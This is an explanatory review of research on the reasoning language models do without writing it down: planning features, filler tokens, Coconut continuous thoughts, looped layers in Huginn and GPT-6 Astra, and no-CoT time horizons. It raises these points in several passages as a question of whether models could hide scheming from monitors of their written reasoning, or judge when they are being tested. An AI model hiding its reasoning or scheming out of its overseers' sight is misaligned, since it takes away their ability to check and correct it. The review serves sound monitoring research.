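English grammar sometimes makes an earlier word depend on a later one. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen tested the Qwen3 models on sentences like this. When the answer needed "a", all of them were usually right. When it needed "an", the 0.6B and 1.7B models still wrote "a" every time, the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time, and the 4B and 8B models fell in between.

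The models' features for the coming noun helped cause the choice of article. Removing these features made the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct. When a model had failed to write "an", multiplying the features' activity by five made it much more likely to do so, even in the 4B and 8B models. Boosting random features did not help.

One objection is that a model may treat "an accountant" as a single unit, which would require no planning. Hanna and Ameisen respond with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The larger models seemed to plan here too, and "is 1 dog left" is unlikely to be a stock phrase. The smaller models could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb, so they wrote things like "there are 1 dog". Results were weaker for Spanish, where the article depends on the noun's gender. The features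 for the upcoming noun responded to the English word, which has no gender.

Maar and colleagues ran a similar test on answers to questions. They built 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and steered the models towards one noun at the end of a question about the other. The answers shifted to the other noun, and the article before it shifted too. This happened in all 23 models, including those with only 1 billion parameters, whereas Qwen3 1.7B had never produced "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's test.

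The difference probably arises because the studies used different measures and prompts. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often a model wrote "an", and their prompts began with two sample answers, "a bicycle" and "an airplane". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the model chose the correct article without such examples. A small model may have a link from the noun to its article that researchers can detect by intervening on it, but that is too weak to overcome the model's general preference for "a".

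Nainani and colleagues studied planning in code using 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B could solve. They classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and could not classify the other 36. One of the planning tasks was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

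This is less convincing than the rabbit experiment because the instructions mention the second element, so the feature may represent part of the request instead of a planned token. Another example is more doubtful still, a formula that includes (*n* + 2), where the researchers found the earliest feature for "2" at the word "find" in the instructions. The task is to find the *n*th tetrahedral number, so at "find" the model apparently had not yet processed the words that specify the formula. The feature can hardly be a plan for the formula, even though it met both criteria.

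The base model, which had no instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the tetrahedral problem, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign feature gave the right answer. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning improves plans that the base model already makes. That is plausible, but the planning tasks may also have been harder in other ways.

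How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information the activations on a prompt carry about each later token. The activations mainly carried information about the next few tokens when the model generated text from an artificial grammar, but carried much more about distant tokens when it had to find a path through a network. That makes sense, because the first step of a path is right only if the rest of the path reaches the goal. But these measurements are not causal, so they meet neither of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

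### Why size is only part of the explanation

Larger models generally do better on these tests. Within the Qwen3 family, article choice, rhyme steering and short plans in prose all improve with size. Jacopin assumes Haiku is two to three orders of magnitude larger than the models in the failed replication, which could explain the failure.

But size alone cannot explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and the larger Llama 3 70B does not. The 70B model's results at the last word also show that a model can rhyme without using the line break. Where a model stores a rhyme may depend on details of its architecture or training that have little to do with how well it plans.

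Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan one task at a time. Planning uses some of a model's capacity, so training will produce it first where it reduces the loss most. English text constantly requires a choice between "a" and "an", while couplets are rare. In support of this view, the attention heads that carry the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B contribute little when the model answers questions. Choosing correctly between "a" and "an" is therefore weak evidence that a model plans its verse, and even weaker evidence that it plans longer texts.

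The open models in these experiments plan a grammatical article, a rhyme or a short phrase, which is far more limited than pursuing a hidden goal that a monitor of written reasoning would miss. But none of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026, which are far more capable and have had much more of the reinforcement learning that Hanna and Ameisen expect to encourage planning. Activation patching would be a practical way to start testing these models because it doesn't require a catalogue of features, but it does require access to a model's activations, so only the developers of closed models can run the test on them.

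## Filler tokens, continuous thoughts and looped layers

An ordinary model that must answer at once can compute only at the positions in its prompt, with a fixed number of layers. Researchers can give a model more computation without having it write readable steps by adding meaningless tokens after the question, feeding the model's final activation back in as its next input, or running some of its layers several times before each token.

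| Method | What it adds | Effect on the Tesla question |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Parallel width: more positions, each with the same number of layers | There are more places to look up Tesla's age, but an 86 that forms at layer 50 still cannot get back to layer 30 |
| Continuous thoughts | A serial channel between positions: the last layer's output at one position enters the first layer at the next | The 86 can return to the first layer as a vector |
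| Looped layers | Serial depth within a position: the same layers run again | The layers around 30 can run again after the 86 has formed |

### Why meaningless tokens can help

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) were the first to show clearly that a transformer can use plain dots to solve a problem it could not solve without them. Other researchers had already trained models with a special pause token and reported gains on various tasks, but Pfau and colleagues chose tasks for which they could explain why extra positions should help.

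In the main task, 3SUM, the model reads a list of short digit strings and has to say whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every column. For 05, 75, 22 and 13 the answer is yes, because the last three give 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 in the first column and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10 in the second.

A list of 12 strings has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. If dots follow the list, the model can use each dot's position to compute the sum of one pair in one layer, then check in the next layer whether a third string brings that sum to zero. At the final position, it only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. The computation at each dot doesn't depend on the results at the others, so they can all run in parallel.

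The researchers trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters. On problems with six strings, it could learn the task with or without dots. On problems with 12 strings, it got every answer right with dots but only 66% without them, which is close to guessing, even though the version without dots trained for five times as long. To check whether the dots held useful results, the researchers froze all of a trained model except its last attention layer, which they retrained with fewer dots available. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% when 60% of them were available.

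Models had difficulty learning to use the dots. Those trained only on examples with dots stayed at about 71% on longer lists, no better than models without dots. The successful models had also trained on examples that wrote out the sums of pairs, which do not depend on one another. When later steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, eight of nine runs failed to benefit from dots, and the ninth hardly used them.

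Dots also cannot replace a long chain of dependent steps. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with any polynomial number of filler tokens can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Researchers generally believe that this class excludes some problems that a sufficiently long written chain can solve, such as deciding whether two points in an arbitrary network are connected.

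### Filler tokens in frontier models

Filler tokens did not improve the scores of Claude 2 or GPT-3.5 on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. They do help newer models. For example, they nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on Greenblatt's three-hop questions.

Open models show smaller gains. Brauer and colleagues found that 50 filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's score from 61% to 70% on questions about the last letter of a recalled name, but only from 21% to 24% on adding two recalled numbers. Kimi K2 improved from 27% to 36% on the addition task when the filler was the numbers from 1 to 50. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect, because those positions cannot attend to the question that follows.

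The researchers who gave GPT-6 Astra 1,000 n-hop lookups also tested it with counting tokens as filler, using the numbers from 1 up to a limit. The table gives its accuracy without filler, adjusted for guessing, and the change in percentage points for each limit.

| Test | No filler | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | Up to 500 | Up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
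| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| Numerical questions about scheming | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |
| N-hop lookup | 100.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The gain of about 12 points in competition mathematics is well established (95% confidence interval 10.0 to 14.6 points), but the gain in science is less certain. Astra's score on N-hop lookup could not improve, and its scores on tests of causal reasoning and of reasoning about other people's beliefs had little room to improve because they were already at least 99%.

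The drop on the scheming questions is harder to explain. That test has only 106 questions, but the drop with 10 numbers is too large to attribute to chance. The extra numbers may interfere with an answer that is itself a number, though competition mathematics also has numerical answers and showed no drop.

It is unclear how the large models learned to use filler, since Pfau and colleagues' small models needed carefully chosen training examples. Ordinary text may contain enough parallel structure to teach the skill, or the developers' unpublished training may include something similar to those examples. The mathematics gain suggests that parts of these problems can be worked out in parallel, but it is not evidence that filler lets Astra follow a longer chain of dependent steps.

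### Feeding the final activation back in

Filler tokens are the same whatever the model has computed so far. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a simple change to how a model produces its steps in which the extra inputs come from the model's own activations.

Normally, the model picks a token and uses that token's vector as its next input. Coconut uses the last-layer activation *h<sub>t</sub>* instead:

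1. The model reads the question, followed by a marker that starts the hidden steps.
2. It takes the last-layer activation at the marker and uses it as the input at the next position.
3. It repeats this a fixed number of times, producing one new vector with each forward pass.
4. A second marker ends the hidden steps, and the model goes back to writing tokens.

If the first marker is at position *i*, the inputs up to a later hidden position *t* are

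$$E_t = [e(x_1), \ldots, e(x_i), h_i, h_{i+1}, \ldots, h_{t-1}],$$

where *e*(*x*) is the ordinary vector for token *x*. Each hidden step therefore adds a full pass through the layers to the longest possible chain of computation, as a written token would. The model also does not have to reduce its state to a single word.

Training follows a curriculum based on stepwise internalization. It starts with complete written solutions, and at stage *k* it replaces the first *k* steps with hidden vectors. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a simplified form of the loss:

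$$\mathcal{L}^{(k)}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p_\theta\left(S^{(k+1 \ldots M)} \mid h_k, x\right)\right]$$

Here *x* is the question, *S*<sup>(*k*+1…*M*)</sup> the steps still written out, and *h<sub>k</sub>* the latest hidden vector. In practice the loss also covers the answer. The loss measures how well the model predicts the remaining text, not how closely a vector resembles the step it replaced. Because producing the vectors doesn't involve choosing tokens, gradients can flow back through the whole chain. Training is slow, however, because the model has to compute the vectors one after another.

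### What the hidden vectors contribute

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and two logic tasks. In ProsQA, the harder logic task, the model receives statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus" and has to find a path from one concept to another through a network with many dead ends. For GSM8K, they used two vectors for each removed step, six in total.

| Method | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
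| Written steps | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Trained on answers alone | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Stepwise internalization | 30.0% | 98.2% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's curriculum with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Coconut's vectors without the curriculum | 14.4% | 76.1% |

On ProsQA, Coconut scored almost 20 points higher than reasoning in written steps. The researchers say this is because one vector can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them together instead of committing to one. In one example, they made the model continue in words after one hidden vector, and "lempus" had the highest probability of four options, at 33%. After two vectors, the model gave 87% to "rorpus", which can be reached through "grimpus" but not through "lempus", so it had evidently not committed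 to "lempus" after the first vector.

This pattern cannot explain the high score, because the same curriculum reached 95.5% with no vectors, and stepwise internalization did slightly better than Coconut. Most of the benefit on ProsQA must come from training on gradually shorter written solutions. A spread of probabilities after the first vector could also just reflect the model's uncertainty.

The vectors matter more on GSM8K. Pause tokens give the model extra positions but don't feed the output of one into the next, so the ten-point gap between Coconut and the pause-token version is a fair estimate of how much that feedback contributes. Coconut scored about nine points below a model that wrote out its steps, but it needed only 8 tokens per problem instead of 25.

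Coconut's four-point lead over stepwise internalization is less informative because the two methods used different deletion schedules. The 30.0% for stepwise internalization comes from Deng and colleagues' own experiments, whose schedule deletes individual tokens. Hao and colleagues' schedule deletes whole steps, and it reached only 21.6% when nothing replaced them. A finer schedule might therefore improve Coconut too.

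CODI, a method from 2025, doesn't use the curriculum. A single model learns to answer both with written steps and with hidden vectors in their place, and training makes its activations just before the answer similar in the two cases. With GPT-2, CODI nearly matched the accuracy of written steps on GSM8K.

We can't infer from high accuracy that the vectors hold the intermediate results in order. When Hao and colleagues decoded the first vector for a word problem, they found quantities from the middle of the calculation. But in Liang and Pan's six-vector CODI model, the earlier intermediate states were unreadable on longer chains. Testing whether the answer depends on a particular vector would require activation patching. The comparison with pause tokens shows that the vectors help on average, but not what information they carry in a particular problem.

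Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, describes a related design from August 2026 called the full-bandwidth transformer. It keeps the written tokens but combines each new one with the previous position's final activation. With this design, a base model with a billion parameters wrote shorter solutions to mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the solutions were no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

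### One loop, step by step

A looped transformer gets more depth by reusing layers. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model called Huginn with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. It has only eight layers, divided into an opening section of two (*P*), a core of four (*R*) and a closing section of two (*C*):

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_0 \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

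The opening layers turn the input tokens *x* into vectors *e*. The model also starts with a state *s*<sub>0</sub> of random numbers at every position. One loop then works as follows:

1. At each position, the model joins *e* and the current state into a vector of twice the usual length.
2. A learned matrix reduces this to the normal length of 5,280 numbers.
3. The result passes through the four core layers, where attention can bring in information from earlier positions.
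4. The output becomes the new state, and the next loop starts with it and the same *e*.

After *r* loops, the closing layers turn the last state into probabilities *p* for the next token. With 32 loops, the input passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. Supplying *e* in every loop keeps the question available, so the result does not depend only on the random starting state.

During training, the number of loops varied randomly around an average of 32, which lets users choose the number later. To save memory, gradients were backpropagated through only the last eight loops. The model could still fail to use its loops. In one failed run, it learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

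The successful model improved with more loops, but how much depended on the task:

| Loops | SciQ (science facts) | ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 84.8% | 23.0% |
| 8 | 91.5% | 32.5% |
| 16 | 93.6% | 34.4% |
| 32 | 93.5% | 38.2% |

On GSM8K, the score rose from 0% with one loop to 42% with 32. The model still wrote out its reasoning in this test, so the loops added computation for each token and did not replace the chain of thought.

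Geiping and colleagues also compared Huginn with a version that ran its core only once. After 180 billion tokens of training, Huginn scored 10% on GSM8K and the other model scored 2%. But Huginn used far more computation per token, so the comparison does not show that repeating layers is better than adding new ones.

Looping seems well suited to two-hop questions because both hops can use the same copy of a fact. But it does not let the model store more facts. Raschka cites experiments from 2025 in which looping improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of memorized information almost unchanged.

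### Fewer loops in later models

Later models have run larger stacks of layers fewer times.

| Model | Parameters | Layers in the model | Passes | Layers applied per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 | 32 through the four core layers | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking | 2.6 billion | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2 | 3 billion | 22 | 2 | 44 |

Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought only a small improvement and made training slower and less stable. Loops take about as much computation as the same number of separate layers, but they save the memory that the extra parameters would need. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that each loop also delays the answer and normally needs its own stored attention data for earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the number of loops.

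SMELT, a September 2026 study with models of up to 54 billion parameters (not counting the token vectors), makes the fairest comparison between looped and unlooped models. As Raschka describes it, the looped models run the middle half of their layers twice, and their layers are narrower to keep the computation per token about the same. The two kinds of model also match in total parameters and attention memory. SMELT estimates that looping reduced the training computation needed to reach a given loss by a useful but modest 7% to 18%.

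To save memory, Geiping and colleagues let Huginn reuse a fixed number of memory slots for its attention data. With 16 slots, the 17th loop overwrites the data from the first. At the next position, the first loop reads the 17th loop's data, so late results can flow back to an early stage of computation without going through a token. Each further position can extend the chain by about 16 loops, even if the tokens in between are only dots. Limiting the loops per token would then no longer limit the length of the hidden computation over a whole text.

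### What the states between loops reveal

Every loop of Huginn produces a state of the same form, so researchers can try to turn each one into words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2025) describes two methods. The logit lens converts a state directly into a score for every token, much as Yang and colleagues did with activations in LLaMA 2. The coda lens first runs the state through the model's last two layers, as if the model had stopped looping at that point.

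*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) applied the logit lens to eight prompts and measured how often the lens's top token matched the one the model went on to write. In Huginn, the two matched at 15% to 25% of positions at every depth examined within the loops. In Ouro, they matched at 1% to 7% of positions partway through a loop, but at 64% to 71% at the points where training had directly rewarded the right next token. In the middle layers of Qwen, an ordinary transformer, the match rate never exceeded 9%.

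The likely reason is that Huginn's training used a varying number of loops, so states at many depths had to be usable for an answer. The intermediate states of looped models may therefore be somewhat easier to read than those of ordinary models. But the measurement shows only when the next word becomes readable. A state could contain the word "radon" without showing whether the model had computed 86 as an intermediate step, and a single word per loop gives much less information than a written chain. Testing whether a looped model relies on a particular intermediate result would still require patching or steering its states.

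### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before Astra's release, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth, another name for looped layers, in part of the model. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, relayed the report and OpenAI researchers' response that the company had limited its use of looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible.

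Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said publicly that the depth of the computation graph for the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not mention loops there, and twice as many ordinary layers would also fit his description. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but noted soon after the release that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

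Nobody outside the company knows how many loops Astra uses. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an online analysis of the report, guesses three or four. It argues that Astra probably has at least half as many layers as GPT-4, so a total depth of at most twice GPT-4's would allow up to four passes. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's layer count either, and if Astra loops only part of its stack, as Huginn does, it could make more passes within the same total depth.

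Pachocki's statement also doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each token or to a whole response, which would matter if Astra reused attention data across loops as Huginn can. Greenblatt also raised the possibility that OpenAI currently keeps the loop count low but could easily increase it. This is plausible because Huginn can run 64 loops after training with an average of 32, but no public evidence shows that Astra can do the same.

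The popular term "neuralese", for reasoning in vectors that people cannot read, tends to blur these distinctions. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains it as sending a finished thought back to the first layer instead of writing it down. That describes both Coconut and looped layers. However, a Coconut model can pass its vectors from one position to the next, whereas an ordinary looped model starts each token with a fresh state and can use earlier positions only through attention.

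Looping may not fully explain how much Astra can do without written steps, including its success on long chains of lookups. Raschka attributes the model's overall strength mainly to better training methods and data. Pachocki (2026) says in *An Alien Mind* that improved pretraining has made OpenAI's models much smarter even without verbalized reasoning, but does not discuss loops. To separate these causes, OpenAI would have to train otherwise similar models with and without looping and test both without written steps.

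## How much models can do without written steps

Two-hop questions and rhyming couplets each test a single skill. To compare models across many kinds of task, researchers estimate a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take to complete tasks that a model solves 50% of the time without written reasoning. Because the horizon measures human time, a model with a three-minute horizon may answer in under a second.

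The method comes from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR uses it to track which software tasks AI agents can complete when they are allowed to reason in writing.

### From success rates to minutes

To calculate a horizon, researchers need a human time for each question and a record of whether the model answered it correctly. They then fit a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If *p*(*t*) is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

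$$\ln \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = b\,(\ln h - \ln t), \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{p(t)}{1 - p(t)} = \left(\frac{h}{t}\right)^{b}.$$

The left side of the second version is the odds of success. At *t* = *h* the odds are even, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *b* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model attempts 300 problems of each of four lengths, with these invented results:

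| Time a person needs | Problems solved | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 240 of 300 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 minutes | 200 of 300 | 2 to 1 |
| 8 minutes | 100 of 300 | 1 to 2 |
| 16 minutes | 60 of 300 | 1 to 4 |

Each doubling of the time halves the odds, so *b* is 1. The curve reaches even odds at four minutes, which is the model's horizon even though none of the problems took that long. Some researchers also report an 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, which here is one minute. In general it is *h* divided by 4<sup>1/*b*</sup>, so the two horizons are far apart when the curve is shallow.

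The method works only if the model fails some of the longer tasks. If this model had solved all 1,200 problems, the curve would not have fallen to 50%, and the estimate of the model's horizon would have depended on guesses about longer problems.

### Two estimates of about three minutes

In December 2025, Greenblatt estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes on mathematics problems, and that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every nine months.

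A broader study, "Think Fast", which Greenblatt co-wrote, followed in June 2026. Ward, Gould and Woodruff explain in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks. These covered mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, software tool use, and safety topics such as hiding messages in text. The team used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in writing.

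The human times assume a person with a calculator, pencil and paper but no language model. For some benchmarks the team had existing timings, and for others they ran small trials. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest, using examples of human times as a guide.

GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, about three minutes. The horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 167 to 691 days. METR's horizon for agents that can reason in writing had doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. The two horizons grew at similar rates until GPT-4, and Ward and colleagues attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning.

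The growth rate changed little when the team dropped any one model or looked at one subject at a time, which gave doubling times of 246 to 387 days. When the team used only the questions with measured human times, the estimated doubling time was 349 days, but the interval ran from 166 to 1,883 days. The evidence for growth is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

The two studies are based on different tasks, so their results don't show that GPT-5.5 is slightly worse than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt used only mathematics, whereas the three-minute figure combines 32 short-answer benchmarks on very different subjects. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 got 100% on simple arithmetic, 39% on competition mathematics and 3% on KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku, so a different mix of benchmarks would have given a different horizon. The estimate for GPT-5.5 is also very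 uncertain, with a 95% interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. The growth rates are easier to reconcile, since nine months is well within the later study's interval.

### Counting tokens instead of minutes

"Think Fast" also measured a question's difficulty by how much a model has to write to solve it. o3-mini, an older OpenAI reasoning model, attempted each question eight times with written reasoning, and the paper took the smallest number of reasoning tokens in any successful attempt. It then fitted the same kind of curve with tokens in place of minutes. GPT-5.5's token horizon was about 1,500, meaning that without written reasoning it solved about half of the questions for which o3-mini needed that many tokens. The token horizon had doubled every 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571 days.

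The narrower interval is partly misleading, because the team allowed for errors in the human times but not in the token counts. Still, the token horizon should give models less credit for recalling facts. A person may need several minutes to work out something that a model remembers, but o3-mini will probably also need few tokens for it.

The 1,500-token figure for GPT-5.5 depends heavily on o3-mini. Ward and colleagues dropped every question that o3-mini never solved, including some of the hardest. They say that the models they tested rarely solved such questions without written reasoning, but this may not hold for much stronger models. The figure also doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 performs 1,500 tokens' worth of steps internally, because it may combine some of them in parallel, as the counter models did.

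If both trends continue, the horizons would reach about 7 minutes and 3,700 tokens by 2028, and about 25 minutes and 12,000 tokens by 2030. Even at the slowest growth rate in the interval, the time horizon would reach almost 10 minutes by 2030. Ward and colleagues think three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or to judge whether it is being tested, but probably not enough for complex long-term scheming. That comparison is rough because few of the benchmarks involve that kind of planning. Ward and colleagues stress that they measured how much reasoning models could do without writing it down, not how much reasoning models actually hide.

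### GPT-6 Astra and the shortage of long tasks

The forecasts soon looked too low. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, published in September 2026, tested Astra on 37 of the same benchmarks, 31 with short answers and six with longer ones. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for GPT-5.5.

On the short-answer benchmarks, the usual fit gave Astra a horizon of 2.5 hours. The researchers do not believe this figure, because the curve is so flat that small changes in the data move the 50% point a long way. The slope is 0.276, which means that doubling a task's length lowers the odds of success by only 17%. When they refit the curve to resampled data, the median horizon was 7.2 hours, and the 95% interval began at 13 minutes and had no meaningful upper limit.

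They therefore added ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question. This doubled the slope and lowered the horizon to 18.7 minutes, with an interval of 8 minutes to 1 hour. They used that interval as their range and thought the true value was probably 15 to 40 minutes.

They chose ten to balance the ten benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered, and checked how much the choice mattered. The table shows the results when the shortest hypothetical tasks take four hours.

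| Hypothetical benchmarks | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 hours | 13 minutes to no upper limit |
| 1 | 1.2 hours | 10 minutes to 219 hours |
| 3 | 43 minutes | 10 minutes to 5.1 hours |
| 10 | 24 minutes | 8 minutes to 1.2 hours |
| 20 | 19 minutes | 8 to 47 minutes |

The lower end hardly changes, so it depends mostly on questions that Astra actually answered. The upper end depends almost entirely on how many failures the researchers assumed.

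They also tried leaving out the benchmarks on which Astra's success did not vary enough between questions. This gave 9.2 minutes, which they think is probably too low because it discards Astra's best results.

### The dispute over the assumed failures

A reader objected that the assumption has no basis in the data. The fitted curve predicts that Astra would solve many two-hour tasks, so anyone who trusts the curve should not assume zero. The reader asked what other evidence, if any, supports the zeros.

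The researchers replied that the curve is uninformative when a model gets nearly everything right. They pointed to Astra's low scores on much shorter tasks, such as sudoku and KenKen, and argued that a suite with longer tasks would surely have included some that Astra could not do at all. They also showed that the median still falls under more cautious assumptions. Adding three benchmarks with tasks of 32, 64 and 128 hours lowers it to an hour, and adding just one with 32-hour tasks lowers it to 1.6 hours. They conceded that the method is not very principled and that the real solution is to build benchmarks with longer tasks.

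The reader was not persuaded, and thought Astra might well solve 60% of tasks that take two to four hours. On this view, Astra has no well-defined horizon, because its success does not fall with task length as the curve assumes. If it did have one, it would be above eight minutes.

The reader has the better argument about the upper limit. It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail tasks that take a person 32 hours or more, but much less reasonable to assume this for tasks of two or four hours. Each benchmark counts equally in the fit, so adding ten hypothetical benchmarks means that about a quarter of the evidence is assumed. The researchers are right that Astra would score zero on some benchmarks with long tasks, but it might do well on others, and their method adds only the failures.

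There is also little evidence about long tasks. Readers of "Think Fast" noticed that nearly all of its short-answer questions that take more than half an hour came from one source, a set of tests of whether a model can spot sabotage by an AI agent. The team replied that leaving out any single benchmark did not materially change the growth trend, and that the benchmarks with longer answers include more long tasks. But two of the sabotage benchmarks are closely related, so removing one at a time may understate their effect on the trend.

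Even the bottom of the disputed range would be well above the earlier trend. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, and with a doubling time of 373 days, a model released that September would have had a horizon of about four minutes. If the researchers' best guess of 15 to 40 minutes is right, Astra has roughly reached the level forecast for 2030. We can't tell from one model whether growth has sped up or jumped once, for instance from an architectural change such as looping.

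### A clearer result in mathematics

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated Astra's horizon on competition mathematics alone at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

The competition mathematics benchmark in the "Think Fast" suite gives a similar result. Astra got 77% of its 897 questions right, which corresponds to a median horizon of 24 minutes (interval 17 to 41 minutes). This estimate doesn't need hypothetical questions, because Astra still fails enough of the real ones. The large improvement in mathematics is therefore better established than any overall figure for Astra.

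However, the institute warned that Astra may have seen some of its test problems in training. The agreement between the two estimates does not rule this out, because competition problems and their solutions circulate widely online, and Astra could have seen problems from both tests.

### One model, many horizons

Astra's results vary so much between benchmarks that a single horizon leaves out most of the information. The table gives each benchmark's own median horizon and the score without written reasoning.

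| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |
| Tower of London (a planning puzzle) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (patterns in coloured grids) | 1% | 55% | 5.7 minutes |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| Spotting sabotage from an agent's actions | 56% | 54% | 2.6 hours |
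| N-hop lookup | 63% | 100% | Too easy to estimate |

A high score does not imply a long horizon. Astra solved 70% of the Tower of London puzzles, but people solve many of them in seconds. It also followed chains of ten lookups without error, yet failed 85% of the KenKen puzzles. This may be because a lookup chain repeats one simple operation, whereas a KenKen solution has to satisfy many conditions at once. People often solve such puzzles by trying a number and going back if it fails. But the need for search cannot fully explain the failures, since chess also involves search and Astra improved greatly at it.

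The longest horizon in the table, 2.6 hours for detecting sabotage, is probably the least impressive. Astra caught slightly less sabotage than GPT-5.5 had, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 1.5%. Much of the human time on this task presumably goes into reading a long record of what the agent did, which a model can process in parallel, so the result is weak evidence that Astra can do hours' worth of reasoning in its activations.

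*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* suggests another comparison with GPT-5.5, based on the median across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable horizons for Astra. The post reports this median as two to three minutes, close to GPT-5.5's three minutes, but the values it lists give a median of about four. Either way, the comparison is biased against Astra because it excludes the benchmarks Astra mastered, while GPT-5.5's figure includes the ones GPT-5.5 mastered. It would imply almost no progress, although Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks and scored 19.5 percentage points higher on average.

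The 80% horizon is much less sensitive to the disputed assumption. It rises only from one minute in the original fit to a minute and a half with the ten hypothetical benchmarks, because the suite has plenty of real questions in that range. In the original fit, the 50% horizon is about 150 times as long as the 80% horizon. The 80% figure is still imprecise, with an interval of 5 seconds to 5.5 minutes in the original fit.

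The one-in-five failure rate on tasks that take a person a minute is also an average over very different tasks. Astra almost never fails at arithmetic but usually fails at KenKen, so a developer who wants to know whether it can do a particular job without written reasoning should test it on that job.

### Memory, contamination and prompting

A model can answer a question immediately because it reasons well or because it recalls useful information. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their suite includes factual recall questions, so it does not measure reasoning alone. For example, Astra scored 89% on graduate-level science questions, up from GPT-5.5's 64%, but some of that gain could come from greater scientific knowledge.

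Contamination is a more specific problem, in which the training data contained the test questions. "Think Fast" released its datasets only on request to reduce this risk, but many of the benchmarks were already public. Contamination seems unlikely to explain all of Astra's progress, since it would have had to affect many unrelated tests at once, but it could still have greatly inflated individual scores. The best check would be to test the model on new problems written after its training, and to measure how long people take to solve them.

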